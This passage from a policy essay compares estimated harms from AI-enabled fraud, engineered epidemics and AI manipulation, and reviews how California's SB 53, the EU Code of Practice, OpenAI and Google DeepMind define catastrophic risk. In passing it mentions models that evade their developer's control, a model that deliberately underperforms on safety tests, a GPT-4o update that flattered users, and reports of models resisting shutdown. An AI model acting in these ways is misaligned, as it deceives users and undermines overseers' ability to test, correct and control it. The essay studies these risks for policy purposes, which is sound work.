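| Righetti, rough average of the simulations | $400 billion |
| Epidemic forecasts, AI passes the virology test, 1 million deaths | $100 billion |
| Epidemic forecasts, AI passes the virology test, 100,000 deaths | $10 billion |
| Epidemic forecasts, AI helps non-experts but safeguards are in place, 1 million deaths | $8 billion |

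Epidemics cost more than fraud in most of these rows, but less in those with good safeguards or smaller epidemics. As with the invented risks A and B, there is a break-even point. If an average epidemic kills a million people, epidemics cost as much as fraud when AI adds between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points to the yearly risk of one. The increase is 0.9 points in Righetti's model, 1.2 in the virology scenario, and only 0.1 in the scenario with safeguards.

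Other assumptions can reverse the order too. The value of $8.3 million per death suits a rich country. At $1 million per death, Righetti's extra deaths would amount to $12 billion a year, less than the losses from fraud. But if only a fifth of the stolen money counts as a loss to society and the rest as a transfer, AI fraud costs $4 billion to $11 billion a year, about the same as epidemics with safeguards.

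Fraud is happening now, whereas the larger estimates for epidemics apply only once AI has reached certain abilities. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will pass Righetti's thresholds within five years would need to halve his $100 billion estimate, or reduce it further if they expect AI to pass them late in that period.

The worst cases are much less sensitive to these choices. In the worst case for fraud, losses would reach $1.4 trillion a year after five more years of rapid growth, even if we count every stolen dollar as destroyed and attribute all fraud to AI. Righetti's upper estimate for a single epidemic is 10 million deaths, or $83 trillion. At $1 million per death, the loss would still be $10 trillion, about seven times the worst-case annual loss from fraud.

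Fraud is far more likely than a large human-caused epidemic to do serious harm in the next five years. It already does serious harm, while even the pessimistic forecasts put the risk of such an epidemic below 10%. But an epidemic could be far worse than anything fraud is likely to do by itself. The expected yearly losses are too uncertain to rank, and they depend heavily on whether governments and companies adopt the safeguards.

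### Forecasting manipulation

Fraud is the easiest harm from AI influence to quantify, because victims lose a sum of money, but it may not be the most dangerous. One Delphi panellist argued that markets, democracies and international law can't work without some agreement about what is true. Another doubted that more misinformation would change much, because people read little and already believe many false things. The panel's percentages don't show which is right, and neither the epidemic study nor Righetti's model covers manipulation.

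A forecast of the same quality for AI manipulation would need to ask about events that people can count. Forecasters could estimate the chance that a national court annuls an election because of AI-run accounts, or that a regulator blames a large bank's failure on AI-made rumours. They could then repeat the estimate, assuming that AI's effect on opinions lasts for a year instead of fading within months. Comparing the two estimates would show whether they think better persuasion leads to disaster, as the virology question did for biology.

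Such a forecast would be harder to score than one about epidemics. Investigators can usually count the deaths in an epidemic, but long after Romania annulled its election, nobody knew how many votes the online campaign had won. Forecasts of slow damage would be even harder to score, because trust can decline for years without any one event for a forecaster to predict.

A model like Righetti's would be hard to apply to AI manipulation because its last step is to estimate the harm. It could multiply the number of people a chatbot reaches by the share it persuades and the share who act, and experiments provide rough values for some of these. Righetti could put a range on the deaths from an epidemic, from 100,000 to 10 million, but there is no comparable range for the harm done when ten million people no longer believe any election result.

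## Which risks laws and AI companies count as catastrophic

Legislators and AI companies have had to decide which risks to guard against without good forecasts of manipulation. Their definitions of catastrophic risk largely determine what a developer tests for before releasing a model. California's SB 53, the European Union's Code of Practice, and the safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover biological weapons, but they differ in how they treat manipulation.

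### California's single incident

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It bans no model, but it makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk and holds them to what they publish. In the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

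- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The statute covers fraud as a form of theft because it expressly includes theft by false pretense, or getting someone's property by lying to them. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already public, according to *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin.

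The table applies the definition to five hypothetical cases.

| Case | Conduct on the list? | Over the threshold? | Single incident? | Catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives a terrorist expert help with a pathogen, and thousands die | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unsupervised AI agent tricks a bank into sending it $2 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A gang uses AI to take $2 billion from a million people in a year | Probably not | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not |
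| Fake customers start a run that destroys a bank | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| People gradually stop believing election results | No | Hard to measure | No | No |

An engineered epidemic would easily qualify as catastrophic, since 51 deaths are enough and the epidemic forecasts started at 100,000. A developer might still argue that the attacker learned nothing from the model that wasn't on the internet. That defence would have some support, because novices in the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

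A fraud has to reach the $1 billion threshold to qualify. Arup lost $25 million. Losses from all the complaints mentioning AI that the FBI received in 2025 total $893 million, which would fall short even if they counted as a single incident. The AI must also act without meaningful oversight, which probably excludes fraud by a gang that directs its own software. Helping a person steal is not covered, although helping a person make a weapon is.

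An earlier draft of California's law might have covered large fraud campaigns. It set the threshold at 100 casualties and referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A year-long fraud on a million people is plausibly one scheme, but hardly one incident. The legislature lowered the threshold to 50 casualties and removed "scheme" and "course of conduct", so the final law covers smaller attacks but probably fewer frauds.

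Restoring those words would not make the definition cover manipulation. The bank run in the table is a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, but spreading the rumour that causes it is neither theft nor a cyberattack. The bank run would count only if the model had also escaped someone's control.

### Europe's list of four

The European Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The Code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or people who make important decisions.

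The provider has the same basic duties for manipulation as for weapons. It must work out scenarios for how the harm could happen, judge how likely and how severe it would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must add safeguards and reassess until the risk is acceptable. A scenario might trace how a novice gets from a first question to releasing a pathogen, or how a political group gets from a first prompt to running a network of fake accounts.

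The EU's definition of systemic risk doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or a single incident. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists harm to democratic processes as an example of systemic risk, so a slow loss of trust can qualify if a model contributes to it. But the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to models, not to finished AI systems. Its signatories do agree to take a model's context into account. TikTok's recommender, which spread the videos in Romania, falls outside the code and is covered by the EU's separate law on online platforms.

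Even if a law imposes the same duties for each risk, the risks may not get equal scrutiny, because the provider first judges what is acceptable. A company could have a demanding test for biological misuse and hardly any test for manipulation.

### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI used to grade its models from low to critical risk on persuasion, as well as on cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It did this under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. A model would have been rated critical for persuasion if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests.

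OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category on April 15, 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion before the change, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Ten days after the change, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The old persuasion tests would probably have missed this, since a model that debates poorly can still agree with everything its users say.

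OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a much higher threshold than California's. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It said it would rely instead on its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and on investigating misuse such as influence operations. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

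The experiments on persuasion partly support this. The effects mostly faded within months, so they don't fit the description of instantaneous or irremediable harm. They were measurable, but only as changes in opinion or small actions, and nobody has shown how to convert a change in opinion into deaths or financial losses.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category. He accepted that many of its dangers call for a response from society, but wrote that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He pointed to the old critical threshold, a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and he was right that society could not easily adapt to one. No published experiment shows a model anywhere near that level, but a company that has stopped tracking persuasion is likely to be late in noticing when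 a model approaches it.

Fortune (2025) quotes a milder interpretation from Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or handle it through its other policies.

In May 2026, OpenAI put manipulation back on one of its lists of risks when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the European Code. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, CBRN and loss of control, but treats it very differently. For CBRN, it defines three tiers of capability. A model reaches the second tier if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, and the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one or can complete the whole process without people.

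The company sets no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. This is a weak response to the Code, which asks providers to assess all four risks.

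The Preparedness Framework may soon change again. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still applied the April 2025 version.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

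Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the manipulation threshold but labels it exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. A model reaches the CBRN threshold if it can help people with low to medium resources in ways that increase expected harm on a severe scale. Only CBRN has a lower "tracked" level, which serves as an early warning and covers harm that is significant but not severe.

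The company recommends the same protection against theft for models that help with CBRN weapons and for manipulative models, including defences against dishonest employees and well-funded criminals, but for different reasons. It says a stolen model that helps with weapons could be highly damaging because some CBRN threats are hard to defend against, but the people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. It argues that stronger protection for a manipulative model would hold back innovation too much to be justified, because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. The bank runs of 2023 are a reason to doubt that harm from influence is always slow.

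The company told Axios that it uses human participants to test for manipulation (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes a procedure much like that of the persuasion experiments, but with two AI groups. One group gets a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, another gets a model without such instructions, and a third, for comparison, uses no AI. The researchers then test for changes in behaviour as well as opinion. They measure efficacy (how well the manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model tries it).

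Testing behaviour as well as opinion is a strength, since the two were almost uncorrelated in the petition experiments. But such experiments measure effects only on people who have agreed to talk to a model. The threshold also requires severe harm, which depends on how many people the model reaches. The framework does not define how large an effect counts as substantial. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at GovAI, welcomes the new version but criticises it for relying on the company's own judgement. The framework does not specify, for instance, who can block a release.

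The framework also puts manipulation under misuse, so that category covers cases where someone deliberately exploits the model. This excludes a chatbot that reinforces its users' delusions because they reward it with approval and, on the ordinary meaning of misuse, a company that tilts its own chatbot towards a candidate.

### What rules about models can cover

There are good reasons to regulate the two dangers differently. A developer can test a model's knowledge of weapons before release, because a knowledgeable answer is dangerous whoever receives it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on CBRN threat scenarios, assessments against both thresholds, external testing, and the possibility that the model deliberately underperforms. If the results are bad, the developer can withhold the model, as it could for any other danger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier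 AI risk* (2026) says OpenAI withheld GPT‑6.1 Astra when the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Developers can also sometimes remove dangerous knowledge from a model's training data. The scientists who designed viruses with AI left viruses that infect humans out of the model's training data. Developers couldn't remove persuasion in the same way, because a model could learn it from novels, sermons, advertisements and letters between friends.

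Whether persuasive text does harm depends mostly on how people use it. A model may write the same speech against a new tax for a candidate to give, which is normal politics, or for someone to post in different versions from 5,000 fake voter accounts, which is deception. Only whoever runs the accounts, or the platform that carries them, can see the difference, so OpenAI prefers to monitor what happens after release.

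Manipulation is also hard to define without including good persuasion. The AI that raised money for Save the Children changed people's behaviour, and so would one that persuaded a frightened patient to have an operation. A rule could focus on lies and hidden identities, but most posts in the Romanian campaign made no false claim that anyone could check.

Governments also have difficulty regulating AI manipulation because a rule about which arguments a model may make is a rule about political speech. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it probably violated the First Amendment. Instructions for making a weapon are also speech, but a ban on them is narrower and has little effect on public debate.

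The contrast is weaker than it appears. Biological knowledge also has good uses, which is why Anthropic loosened its blocks on biology questions. Monitoring after release works only for models that stay on the company's computers, and a persuasive model can be small enough to run on a laptop. No company can watch what people do with a model they have downloaded, so testing before release is the developer's last chance to catch problems with such models.

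### Harm that never arrives all at once

California's SB 53 applies its damage threshold to single incidents, so it excludes harm that accumulates gradually, however large the total. At the rate estimated from American data, fraud involving AI would cost between $95 billion and $265 billion worldwide over five years. That is at least 95 times the threshold, but most of it would come from thefts of a few thousand dollars or less, none of which would count. If Kasirzadeh is right that catastrophe can result from many smaller harms, a developer could comply fully with SB 53 while contributing to one. The law's definition is therefore no evidence that weapons are the greater danger.

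OpenAI's criteria are less restrictive in principle, because a slow harm could qualify if it were irremediable. But the harm would also have to be measurable, and there is no good measure of lost trust. A company has little reason to develop a measure for a risk it has decided not to track.

But a threshold based on totals would be hard to apply. Before releasing a model, a developer can ask whether it could help someone cause a single disaster, but can't predict what share of next year's fraud will involve that model rather than a competitor's, or how many of those scams would have worked without AI. Legislators would also have to choose a period for adding up losses, and almost any common crime would count as a catastrophe if the period were long enough.

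Other laws already deal with some of these harms. British banks must refund many fraud victims, and American states have used consumer protection laws against Meta and OpenAI. These laws mostly apply after the damage is done, often years later. SB 53 is meant to make companies look for dangers in advance.

A modest addition would be to require large developers to publish regular counts of the scam networks and influence operations they find, and of users who show signs of delusion. OpenAI has already published estimates of how many of its users show such signs. The counts would be incomplete, and companies that looked harder would appear worse because they would find more cases. But regulators could see whether the numbers were rising without first agreeing on how much harm counts as a catastrophe.
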